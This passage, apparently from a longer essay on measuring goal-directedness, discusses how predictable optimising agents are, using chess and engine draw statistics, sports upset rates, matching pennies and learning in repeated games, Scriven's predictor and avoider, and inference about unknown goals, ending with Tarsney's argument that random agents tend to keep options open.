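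The Elo formula doesn't determine which of these to expect. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out what draw rate the system would need for its updates to make statistical sense. If Φ is the expected score, the probabilities are Φ² for a win, (1 − Φ)² for a loss and 2Φ(1 − Φ) for a draw. Evenly matched players would then draw half their games at every level of skill, which Szczecinski and Djebbi consider unrealistic.

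In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move and may usually consult chess programs. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in draws, while weaker players draw much less often. A player who draws 95% of the time and wins every other game scores an average of 0.525 points per game. The Elo formula predicts 0.57 for a player rated just 50 points above the opponent, which is too high for two players who draw this often. Glickman designed a replacement in which stronger players are more likely to draw, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted it in 2023.

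### One player against three opponents

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, used 3.9 million tournament games to estimate how often players of different ratings win, draw and lose. The table shows their estimates for a player rated 2100 from 2015 to early 2020, averaged across White and Black. The last column compares each forecast with the forecast for an equal opponent.

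| Opponent's rating | Win | Draw | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 59% | 23% | 18% | 0.19 bits |
| 2100 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0 bits |
| 2300 | 15% | 27% | 58% | 0.20 bits |

The player's goal and skill are the same in every row. Only the opponent changes, so the gain depends on the pairing, not on the player alone. Against the 2300-rated opponent, the observer can again make a useful forecast, but the forecast is that the player will probably lose.

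The table also shows that an expected score can overstate the chance of winning. Against the weakest of these opponents, the formula gives the player an expected score of 0.76, but the actual score is about 0.70 and the actual chance of winning is only 59%.

Each player's skill matters a great deal to the forecast, even though the gain between equals is zero. In the earlier baseline, a random mover has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, again ignoring draws. Learning that the player is instead the opponent's equal raises that chance to 50%, a gain of about 9 bits. Because the forecast depends on both players' skill, changing the opponent can serve as a test for goals.

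### Upset rates in sport

Evenly matched contests are common, partly because organisers want them. Tournaments and online platforms use ratings to pair players of similar strength, and some sports leagues share revenue among their teams or let the weakest team pick first from the new players.

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, measured how even such contests are, using more than 300,000 games from five leagues in England and the United States. They rebuilt the standings for each day and, when two teams with different records met, treated the team with the better record as the favourite. A win by the other team counted as an upset, and a tie as half an upset. An upset rate of 0.5 would mean that the standings did not help to predict the winner.

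| League | Years | Games | Upset rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English football, top division | 1888–2005 | 43,350 | 0.452 | 0.007 bits |
| Major League Baseball | 1901–2005 | 163,720 | 0.441 | 0.010 bits |
| National Hockey League | 1917–2004 | 39,563 | 0.414 | 0.021 bits |
| National Basketball Association | 1946–2005 | 43,254 | 0.365 | 0.053 bits |
| National Football League | 1922–2004 | 11,770 | 0.364 | 0.054 bits |

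The last column compares the favourite's chance of winning, taken as one minus the upset rate, with a coin toss. That chance is only approximate in sports where ties are common, such as English football, in which they made up about a quarter of the results. Even in the most predictable league, the favourite's advantage equals a lead of less than 100 Elo points.

A team's record is a rough guide to its strength, so some of the upsets may be wins by the better team. To check for this, Ben-Naim and colleagues left out games between teams with nearly equal records, which changed the upset rate by less than 0.005 on average. Leaving out the first half of each season instead changed it by less than 0.007. They did not use other information, such as where the game took place, although home teams had 54% of the wins in the 2005 baseball season. The gains in the table therefore come from the standings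 alone, and an observer who also knew about injuries and venues should do better.

*Randomness in Competitions*, a later review by Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), suggests that leagues may aim for an upset rate of around 0.4 because less predictable games attract more interest. This is speculation, but if it is right, some of the difficulty in predicting results is deliberate.

### What "both sides are strong" still predicts

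One reply is that the observer should ask about something other than who will win. The strengths of two strong sides may cancel out on that question, but they could still make other things about the game predictable.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), found that chess players blunder less as their ratings rise, but that the position matters more. They measured the danger of a position by the share of its legal moves that are blunders. Adding 0.2 to that share affected the blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when the share was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3. Predicting mistakes therefore requires looking at the position as well as the ratings.

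Games between strong sides can also be long, because neither gives the other an easy win. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is a competition between chess programs. The median game lasted about 79 moves in one recent final, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), and 81.5 moves in the top division the following season, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 premier division statistics* (2025). A forecast of a long game is less reliable when people play, because they can agree to a draw or repeat moves early on.

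Draws are the strongest evidence for the reply. Steinitz, who became the first world champion in 1886, wrote that good play by both sides should lead to a draw. Yet The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in his own title match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The article attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (Qi, 2026) gives current draw rates of up to about 65–75% for elite players and 95% for top engines. All 12 slow games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn.

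Before strong engines, a world championship in correspondence chess could be one-sided. Hans Berliner won the fifth with a score of +12, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the final that ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten were wins only because one of the finalists had died. The ten players who won those games shared the title.

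Opponents must be strong as well as evenly matched to produce draws like these. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had the engine Stockfish play 17,400 games against itself, with both sides at the same strength setting in each game. The draw rate was 1.1% at the weakest of three settings, 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the strongest. All three settings were far below Stockfish's full strength.

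Human tournaments show a similar effect when everyone improves together. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the draw rate rose from about 24% before the Covid pandemic to about 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The rise followed the release of a much stronger free version of Stockfish in September 2020. They could not observe who used it, so the link is plausible but not proven. If players at every level did improve, draws would have become more common, but ratings would have changed little because they depend on players' results against one another.

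Draw rates can be used to calculate how much knowing that both players are strong helps to predict whether a game will be drawn. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's earlier data, two players rated 1700 drew 27% of the time, which is the baseline here. Two players rated 2300 drew 40% of the time, so knowing their strength adds only 0.06 bits of information. At 70%, a typical draw rate for elite players, the gain is about 0.58 bits. At the 95% draw rate of top correspondence players, it is about 1.5 bits, whereas a forecast of the winner can gain at most 1 bit over a coin toss. The reply is therefore right for the very strongest players, at least when the game begins from the usual position.

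### How the choice of openings changes the forecast

TCEC's organisers set the first moves of each game so that the engines don't begin from the usual starting position. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. For the 2025 final, Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes 50 openings, some from the games of past grandmasters and some from a collection called Unbalanced Human Openings. The unbalanced ones give one side an advantage from the start.

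Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in 100 games for a 2019 final but only 36 for the final of January to April 2026. The engines became stronger over those years, so the choice of openings explains the drop much better than worse play does. Against the same 27% baseline, a draw rate of 36% gives a gain of only 0.03 bits. An observer who knew how strong the engines were but not how the organisers chose the openings would have expected far too many draws.

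With these openings, the colour of the pieces can be more informative than the player's identity. In a hobbyist's test using the 2026 openings, *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, White had won 50.4% of the first 1,196 games and Black 1.6%, and the rest were draws. Knowing which side is White improves a forecast that ignores colour by about 0.42 bits per game. In the 2026 final, Stockfish won 41 games and Reckless won 23. Knowing those frequencies in advance would have improved a forecast that treated the engines as equals by only about 0.04 bits per game.

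The test also supports another prediction, that strong opponents will punish mistakes. A bad opening amounts to a mistake that the organisers make for a player, and the side with the advantage almost never lost. But the engines swap colours and play the same opening again, so they often win once each, and the two wins cancel out.

When one engine is slightly stronger, the winner of a long match is easier to predict than the winner of a single game. If Stockfish's results in the 2026 final reflect its true chances in each game, and the games are independent, it would win a 100-game match about 99% of the time. That is a gain of about 0.9 bits over a coin toss, compared with 0.04 bits for a single game. Stockfish has won 12 TCEC seasons in a row. If two engines were exactly equal, the observer would still have even odds of predicting the winner, however many games they played.

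Draws are also hard to predict from the players' goals, because both players would rather win. To forecast a draw, an observer has to know that good play from the starting position leads to one, or have a record of earlier games between similar players. Knowing the players' goals would add little to that record. Their goals become useful again when the incentives change. Qi found a lower draw rate than usual among players rated at least 2700 in March 2026, and partly attributed it to the Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

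Go games almost never end in draws, so knowing that two equal players are both strong does not help to predict the result. Their strength shows in their moves. Ben-Moshe and Genesove cite a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that professional Go players made better moves, as judged by an engine, after neural-network programs appeared.

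## Opponents who respond to being predicted

A strong chess move usually stays strong even if the opponent sees it coming. But in some other contests, a move works only if the opponent doesn't expect it, so optimising well partly means being hard to predict.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time, showing heads or tails. The matcher wins a penny from the other player if the coins agree and loses one if they differ. If the other player showed heads 60% of the time, the matcher could show heads every time and win 60% of the rounds. Only a 50/50 mix gives an opponent no pattern to exploit. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own), in which both players choose heads or tails at random, with equal probability.

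An observer who knows the payoffs, and knows that both players are optimal, can work out that each move has a probability of 50%. That is the same as the baseline, so this knowledge does not improve the forecast. Unequal prizes help only slightly. If the matcher wins three pennies when both coins show heads, and one penny still changes hands after any other result, both players should show heads a third of the time. Knowing this improves a 50/50 forecast by about 0.08 bits per move.

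Players who fall short of the optimum are easier to predict. *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game* measures the entropy, or randomness, of people's choices in blocks of 20 rounds. It tends to be low when someone follows a simple rule, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. If such a rule correctly predicts the player's choice 70% of the time, an observer who spots it gains about 0.12 bits per move. A better player would avoid the mistakes that make this gain possible.

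The totals are still predictable. If at least one player chooses by tossing a fair coin, there is about a 96% chance that each player will win between 40 and 60 of the next 100 rounds.

### Prizes of unknown value

When the prizes are known, each player can at least predict the other's probabilities. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that a little uncertainty about the other player's tastes can make even those probabilities unpredictable. In their example, A and B each show heads or tails once a day, and one then buys the other a treat. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. Their tastes never change, but neither player knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for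 it.

At first, Foster and Young assume that the players care only about today's treat. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending with heads. A expects tails next and, being rational, will show tails to match. But if B also forecasts well, she expects A to show tails and shows heads instead, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both players can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other knows roughly with what probabilities.

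A perfectly rational player randomises only between options that have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability p, she is indifferent only if

p · u(buy cone) + (1 − p) · u(eat chips) = p · u(drink coke) + (1 − p) · u(buy shake).

The left side is the value to B of showing heads, and the right side is the value of showing tails. Suppose that buying either treat lowers her satisfaction by 1 unit, that a coke is worth 1 unit, and that p is 0.45. The two sides are then equal only if the chips are worth 7/11 of a unit, or about 0.636. If the chips are worth 0.64, heads is better by 0.002 units, and B will show heads for certain.

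Foster and Young draw each player's tastes once, at random, from a continuous range of values. B's forecast on a given day depends only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far, so she could hold only finitely many forecasts that day. For each forecast, the tastes that would make her exactly indifferent have probability zero. The probability that she is exactly indifferent on any day at all is therefore also zero.

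Their theorem extends this to players who plan ahead. It has five conditions.

1. The basic game has two players and a finite number of moves, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives every move some probability. Matching pennies qualifies.
2. Before play begins, a random draw from a continuous distribution changes each payoff by a small amount. The players know the distribution, but each knows only his own final payoffs.
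3. They repeat the game for ever and see all the past moves.
4. Each maximises his expected payoff given his forecasts. He may care about the future to any degree, as long as he discounts it somewhat.
5. He may forecast by any learning rule that relies only on the observed moves.

A player learns to predict, in Foster and Young's sense, if the average squared gap between his forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. He can therefore learn to predict and still make occasional bad forecasts. If the range of the random changes is small enough, it is certain, for all payoffs except a set of probability zero, that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

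The proof for patient players is roughly as follows. Each player can guarantee himself about zero by tossing a coin, and their winnings add up to about zero. So if both forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to win much. But a player who was almost sure to show heads would give the other a nearly certain win, so both must randomise, round after round. To do so, a player must be indifferent between, for example, a long run of heads and a long run of tails, and the payoffs that produce such a tie have probability zero.

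The working version describes bad forecasts in almost every period, but the abstract of Foster and Young's published *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) claims them only for a positive fraction of the time. The errors are still large when they happen. For example, forecasting 50% for an opponent who is certain to show heads gives a log loss 1 bit higher per round than a correct forecast.

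The theorem requires only slight uncertainty about goals, because the random changes to the payoffs can be tiny. But it depends heavily on the players being perfectly rational. If B accepted any option within 0.002 units of the best, she could toss a coin to choose in the example above, and A could learn to expect that. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this sense, and who drop a hypothesis about their opponents when it fails a test against recent moves.

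### Beliefs with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), published eight years before Foster and Young's article, gives conditions under which players do learn to predict each other. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the strategies actually in use a positive probability, however small, the players eventually predict the future course of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

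A small grain is enough. A player who initially gives the true strategy a probability of 1/1,024 will score at most 10 bits worse over the entire infinite game than someone who knew the strategy all along, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

Predicting an opponent is difficult because each player's strategy depends on what that player believes about the other's. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until betrayed, and then defect for ever. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually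 uses. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperating first and then copying the other's last move), the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that this problem is widespread. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain he would not use. Neutrality means, roughly, that the set of strategies a player considers is not selected to produce an equilibrium and includes trivial variants of those strategies.

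An example in Nachbar's 1996 working version uses matching pennies. Each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a coin every round. A natural best reply is for the matcher to copy the other's first move in every later round, and for the mismatcher to play the opposite. Neither player considered that the other might play this way. If both open with heads, the matcher stays with heads and the mismatcher switches permanently to tails. The matcher has then seen one heads and one tails, so he concludes that he is facing a coin-tosser. He loses every round from then on, but sees no reason to change, because heads and tails are equally good against a coin-tosser.

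A longer list of strategies doesn't solve the problem, because the best replies become more complicated too. Nachbar also points out that a strategy can defeat any rule for forecasting the next move by always making the move to which the rule gives the lower probability. He concludes that players can both optimise and predict only if they are a good part of the way to equilibrium before the game begins. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result.

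Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where players gain by making compatible choices.

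Leike and colleagues found a more general solution using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. They use it to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends this work. In its version of matching pennies, players who know the game and care little about the future end up choosing each side with a probability close to 50%.

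Wyeth and colleagues explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. Nachbar's result requires that for every randomising strategy the players consider, they also consider a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising one might make. The class of strategies that Wyeth and colleagues use includes randomising strategies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, whereas this class is countable. The oracle's answers are also flexible enough to make two moves exactly equal in value, a tie that has probability zero in Foster and Young's setting.

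The strategies are only "limit computable", which means that a program can approximate them better and better, but nobody can tell when an approximation is good enough. Players who always make the best reply to their beliefs must also know what game they are in to be sure of reaching equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two such players who don't know the game, and who each expect disaster if they depart from a habit. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so they never reach equilibrium. But Leike and colleagues prove that players can approach equilibrium in an unknown game if they use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible environment at random, according to how probable the player currently thinks it is, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The randomness makes the players explore enough to learn what they are facing.

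### What an onlooker can still see

Foster and Young stress that their result is about the players. An outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. In fictitious play, for example, each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions as a forecast of the next move, and makes the best reply. When both players do this in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach 50/50, even though neither chooses at random.

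Suppose the matcher starts as if he had already seen 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and the mismatcher as if she had seen 2 heads and 1.5 tails. The matcher then shows 3 tails, then 7 heads, then 11 tails, while the mismatcher shows 1 tail, then 5 heads, then 9 tails, then 13 heads. Each run is four rounds longer than that player's previous one. An onlooker who always bet that the matcher would repeat his previous move would be wrong only twice in the first 21 rounds. The players miss this pattern because they count each other's heads and tails but ignore the order. Nachbar notes that in some larger games fictitious play produces cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but not to the players.

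The onlooker's advantage lasts only while the players don't react to the onlooker's bets. If the mismatcher learned of the bet and began using the same prediction, the matcher would lose money on his runs and have a reason to stop producing them.

### The predictor and the avoider

Philosophers had argued about a similar case in the 1960s, and their dispute was mainly about computing time. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagines a predictor and an avoider, who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that the avoider would choose option one, the avoider would discover this and choose option two. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

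Scriven considers the objection that someone who always does the opposite of what a predictor expects is perfectly predictable. If there are two options, a third party who knows the prediction also knows the choice, a gain of 1 bit over a coin toss. If there are ten, the third party can rule out only the predicted option, which is worth about 0.15 bits. The predictor gains nothing in either case. Scriven adds that this person may also want to surprise the third party, although with n options he can defeat at most n − 1 predictors.

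Scriven thinks this is compatible with determinism, but he rejects the idea that a determined choice must be predictable. A programmer could easily give a computer the avoider's motive, and its choice would still have causes that someone could explain afterwards.

In 1966, Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* identified a hidden premise in Scriven's argument, that the predictor can have enough computing power to finish the prediction while the avoider has enough to reproduce it. If the predictor lacked that power, its failure would show only that it was too weak. But how much each needs depends on how much the other uses. Suppose that simulating the other side always takes one step more than the other side takes. If the avoider can take 500 steps and the predictor 1,000, the avoider has to choose before he can find out the prediction, and the predictor succeeds. If the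 limits are reversed, the predictor never finishes. Scriven's argument requires both to finish, but they cannot both finish, whatever their limits.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider who defeats it, but they deny that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor. An avoider with unlimited computation could defeat them all, but if the predictor also had unlimited computation, each would wait for the other and the calculation would never end.

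This matters for the prediction-cost criterion, which attributes a goal to a system when doing so makes predictions better or reduces the computation they need. The earlier comparison assumed that each simulation needed a fixed amount of computation, such as 1,000 units for the airport driver. An avoider can increase the amount needed to simulate him by thinking for longer. The predictor can't use the avoider's goal in place of the simulation either, because knowing the goal gives the predictor no information about what he will do, though it gives 1 bit of information to a third party who has seen the prediction.

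A later thesis, *On the Essential Unpredictability of Certain Human Actions and Certain Mechanical Processes*, argues that complete and precise prediction is impossible even for some mechanical processes in a deterministic world. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, denies that any evidence could establish the predictor's skill. Scriven, by contrast, had accepted that a trial period could show a predictor to be reliable, though the avoider could then use the record of that trial against the predictor.

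Leike and colleagues describe a precise version of the avoider, a program that queries a reflective oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the less likely one according to the oracle's answer. The oracle's answer is consistent only if it is random, with equal chances of 1 and 0. The program then outputs each half the time, so neither answer is wrong. This avoids a contradiction, but the forecast has no predictive gain. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, so the oracle is not the predictor that Scriven's argument needs.

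### Forecasts that a crowd can use

A public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Herbert Simon showed, in a result Scriven discusses, that a pollster can sometimes forecast a vote exactly by allowing for the effect of publishing the forecast. Suppose that a candidate would get 56% of the vote without a poll, and loses one percentage point for every five points the published forecast is above 50%. If the pollster publishes a forecast of 55%, she loses one point and gets 55%, as forecast.

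Scriven replies that reactions can be abrupt. If the candidate would get 52% when the poll shows her at 50% or below, and 48% when it shows her ahead, no published figure can be right. Matching pennies has the same kind of jump, because the best reply switches from heads to tails as the forecast passes 50%. Players can produce a value in between by randomising, but an electorate has no similar way to do so.

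In financial markets, a forecast can lose its value when traders act on it. If traders expect the price of wheat to be higher tomorrow, they buy today, which raises today's price until the expected profit disappears. The economist Paul Samuelson proved this idea in 1965. He assumed that the price of a contract for future delivery always equals the expected price at delivery, given what people know at the time. Under this assumption, the best forecast of tomorrow's contract price is today's price.

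Suppose wheat will sell for 120 after a bad harvest and 80 after a good one, and both are equally likely, so a contract for the wheat costs 100 today. Tomorrow's weather report will put the chance of a bad harvest at either 75% or 25%, with equal probability. The price will then move to 110 or 90, so the average change is zero. Knowing the traders' goals does not help an observer predict the direction, but an observer who knows about the report can still predict a large move.

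Unlike the avoider, traders don't care about being unpredictable. They remove the pattern by profiting from it. Knowing their goals, we can predict that an obvious opportunity for profit will not last if enough traders see it and can afford to act. Samuelson's proof assumes that prices already reflect expectations, so it can't show that those conditions hold in a real market.

### Two mice and one piece of cheese

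In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that mutual influence also makes attempts to measure goals fail, as part of their argument that no such measure is objective. They criticise MEG, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that compares a goal-based forecast of a system's decisions with chance. In the example "Two Mice", two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows where the cheese is, but each can smell it and see the other's decision, and they move simultaneously.

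Each mouse's decision therefore depends on the other's, and a diagram of the influences contains a loop. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the usual method, which breaks the overall probability into a chain of conditional probabilities, does not work on a loop. They conclude that the problem is computationally intractable. Game theory offers ways to deal with the loop, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what each thinks about the other.

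The exponential growth is a real problem in large games, but the loop alone does not make a game intractable. If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, numbering the moves in time removes the loop. If they choose at the same moment, neither can see the other's choice, so each has to form an expectation about it. Matching pennies has that structure and can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

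An observer who only wants to measure one mouse's goal may not have to solve the game. Leike and colleagues include the other agents' policies in a "subjective environment", which a single agent faces as if it were alone. An observer could likewise compute MEG for one mouse by treating the other's policy as part of the grid. The second mouse can still respond to the first, because a policy includes its responses. But the observer has to know that policy, and the score may no longer apply if the second mouse changes it.

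In this calculation, a matching pennies player who randomises perfectly scores zero for the goal of winning, because no model can predict fair coin tosses better than chance. An actual coin would get the same score. The observer can tell them apart by changing the opponent, for example to one who shows heads 60% of the time. A matcher who wants to win and notices the bias will start showing heads every round, which raises his score to 1 bit per decision, while the coin's score stays at zero.

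## When the observer does not know the goal

A player in matching pennies is hard to predict because he avoids any pattern his opponent could exploit. A driver with no opponent can be just as hard to predict if the observer doesn't know where he is going.

### Averaging over possible goals

An observer in this position has to consider every goal the driver might have. Let O be the outcome and G the driver's goal. The forecast for a place o is the average of the forecasts that the observer would make for each goal g, weighted by the probability of that goal:

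p(o) = Σ P(g) · p(o | g).

Statisticians call this a mixture. Its entropy has two parts:

H(O) = I(O;G) + H(O|G).

H(O|G) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain, on average, if the observer learned the goal. The mutual information, I(O;G), is the uncertainty that learning the goal would remove. If the driver always reaches the one place he has in mind, H(O|G) is zero and I(O;G) equals the observer's uncertainty about the goal, so a perfectly competent driver can be completely unpredictable.

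In the city with 1,024 stopping places, the baseline gives every place the same probability, so the predictive gain is 10 bits minus H(O). The table shows the gain for a driver who never misses.

| What the observer believes about the destination | H(O) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| It is the airport | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| It has a 50% chance of being the airport, and the other places share the rest equally | 6 bits | 4 bits |
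| It is one of 256 equally likely places | 8 bits | 2 bits |
| It could equally well be any of the 1,024 places | 10 bits | 0 bits |

Here, a guess about the driver's destination that has a 50% chance of being right is twice as useful as knowing for certain which quarter of the city the driver is heading for.

If the driver reaches his chosen place only 95% of the time, the gain with 256 candidates drops from 2 bits to about 1.7. The same unreliability reduced the gain by 0.8 bits when the observer knew the destination. The reduction is smaller here because the observer's prediction was already less precise, but a surprising stop now leaves the observer unsure whether the driver had an odd goal or took a wrong turn.

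Watching the car doesn't help at first. After three turns it can reach only 128 of the destinations, but that would also be true if the driver chose each turn by tossing a coin. When all 1,024 destinations are equally likely, an observer can't tell from a single trip whether the driver has a goal.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related problem in the first comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Optimization*. He wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences unless we have a narrow enough prior over possible preferences. He added that this didn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

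Yudkowsky replied that a Bayesian will believe a system is optimising only if beliefs about its preferences allow predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. This is in effect the test he applied to the string of 30 coin flips, where describing a mind's preferences had to shorten the description of later events.

Naming one of the 1,024 places in the city takes 10 bits. A record of one trip takes 10 bits whether it lists where the car stopped or names the driver's goal and leaves the reader to infer that he got there. For five trips to the same place, listing the stops takes 50 bits, but naming the goal takes only about 10. If the driver picks a new destination every day, naming his goals never saves any bits.

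Yudkowsky also explained why the problem rarely arises in practice. Most things that people find it useful to call optimisers have preferences that last longer than the time between observations. Things of the same kind, such as humans, also tend to have similar preferences. He thought that merely suspecting such stability gave an observer enough of a prior to deal with aliens or evolution.

The suspicion can be weak. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the driver always goes to the same place, which could be anywhere, and a 99% chance that he tosses coins. The first trip doesn't change these probabilities. But if the second trip ends in the same place as the first, the odds of a fixed destination rise by a factor of 1,024, which brings its probability to about 91%. The observer's forecast for the third trip is then worth about 8.7 bits.

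A car that mechanically repeated the same turns would also stop in the same place every day. Later in the thread, Yudkowsky wrote that he would call something an optimisation process only if it reached the same goal on several occasions, under different conditions and from different starting points. The mechanical car would fail this test because it would stop somewhere else if it started from another street.

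Orseau and colleagues had to choose a list of possible goals for their comparison of agents and devices, and they allowed only four, each a coloured balloon in the grid. They also used a version in which the system can change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so changes become rarer over time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) follows their method with a much longer list of goals. It gives equal weight to every accessible square of a grid and to one further goal whose position can vary from run to run.

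A longer list of possible goals makes forecasts worse, but the total loss is limited, as it is for players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth. With n equally weighted goals, the loss is at most log₂(n) bits, or 2 bits for the four balloons. This limit holds only if the list includes the true goal and the goal doesn't change.

Yudkowsky's reply therefore guards against goals invented after the event, but the observer still needs a prior. Stability doesn't help on a stranger's first trip, when the observer can rely only on what people in general want. Another commenter objected that our models of what intelligent beings should prefer come from our own preferences. Anyone who applies these models to alien or artificial minds would have to justify ruling out the alternatives.

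An observer can also detect stability without knowing exactly what has stayed the same. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse running towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just something to relieve its hunger. They argue that tests for goals assume that someone can list the possible goals and tell them apart.

How much this matters depends on how much the next outcome varies between the possible goals. When the Monday taxi passenger's flight moves to the other airport, the record of past trips doesn't show whether the driver's goal was to reach the flight or the usual airport. An observer who considers both goals equally likely will give each airport a 50% chance. That forecast is still worth 9 bits, only 1 bit less than if the observer knew the goal. The loss would be much greater if the record fitted hundreds of goals that now led to different places.

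### Steps that serve most goals

An observer who can't predict the destination can sometimes predict a step on the way. Suppose the car is low on fuel, and 90% of the 1,024 destinations are too far away to reach without refuelling. If all the destinations are equally likely, a driver who refuels only when he needs to has a 90% chance of stopping for fuel. If a driver without a destination would have a 1% chance, the forecast "he will stop for fuel" is worth

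0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits.

The observer is still no better able to predict where the car will end up. Even seeing the driver stop for fuel hardly helps, because it rules out only a tenth of the destinations, which is about 0.15 bits of information. But the stop is strong evidence that he has a destination, since a driver with one is 90 times as likely to stop as a driver without one.

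Arbital makes a similar point with the example of an alien machine. People who found it might have no idea what it was for, but if it had hard metal pipes that kept their shape and superconducting cables that carried power efficiently, they could infer that something intelligent had designed it. This inference applies instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals call for the same intermediate means, such as a supply of energy. Arbital notes that an observer may be surer of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals.

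The people who find the machine are reasoning backwards from a finished design, and they can recognise good cables because they know the problem that cables solve. They might predict that the next stretch of cable will waste little power too, but they could not predict what the machine would do with the power.

### What a random agent will choose

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much an observer can predict about an agent whose final goals are completely unknown. Tarsney imagines drawing the agent's utility function at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike, leaves every range of utilities possible, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximises its expected utility. Tarsney describes each of its options by the lotteries (sets of probabilities for the final outcomes) that the option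 makes available.

If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger option. Suppose an agent can settle for outcome X now or keep a free choice between X and Y. It will keep the choice open if it prefers Y, and pick at random if it prefers X, since both options are then equally good. Ignoring ties between X and Y, it keeps the choice open 75% of the time, a gain of about 0.19 bits over a coin toss. If the free choice covers ten outcomes instead of two, the figure rises to 95%, a gain of about 0.71 bits.

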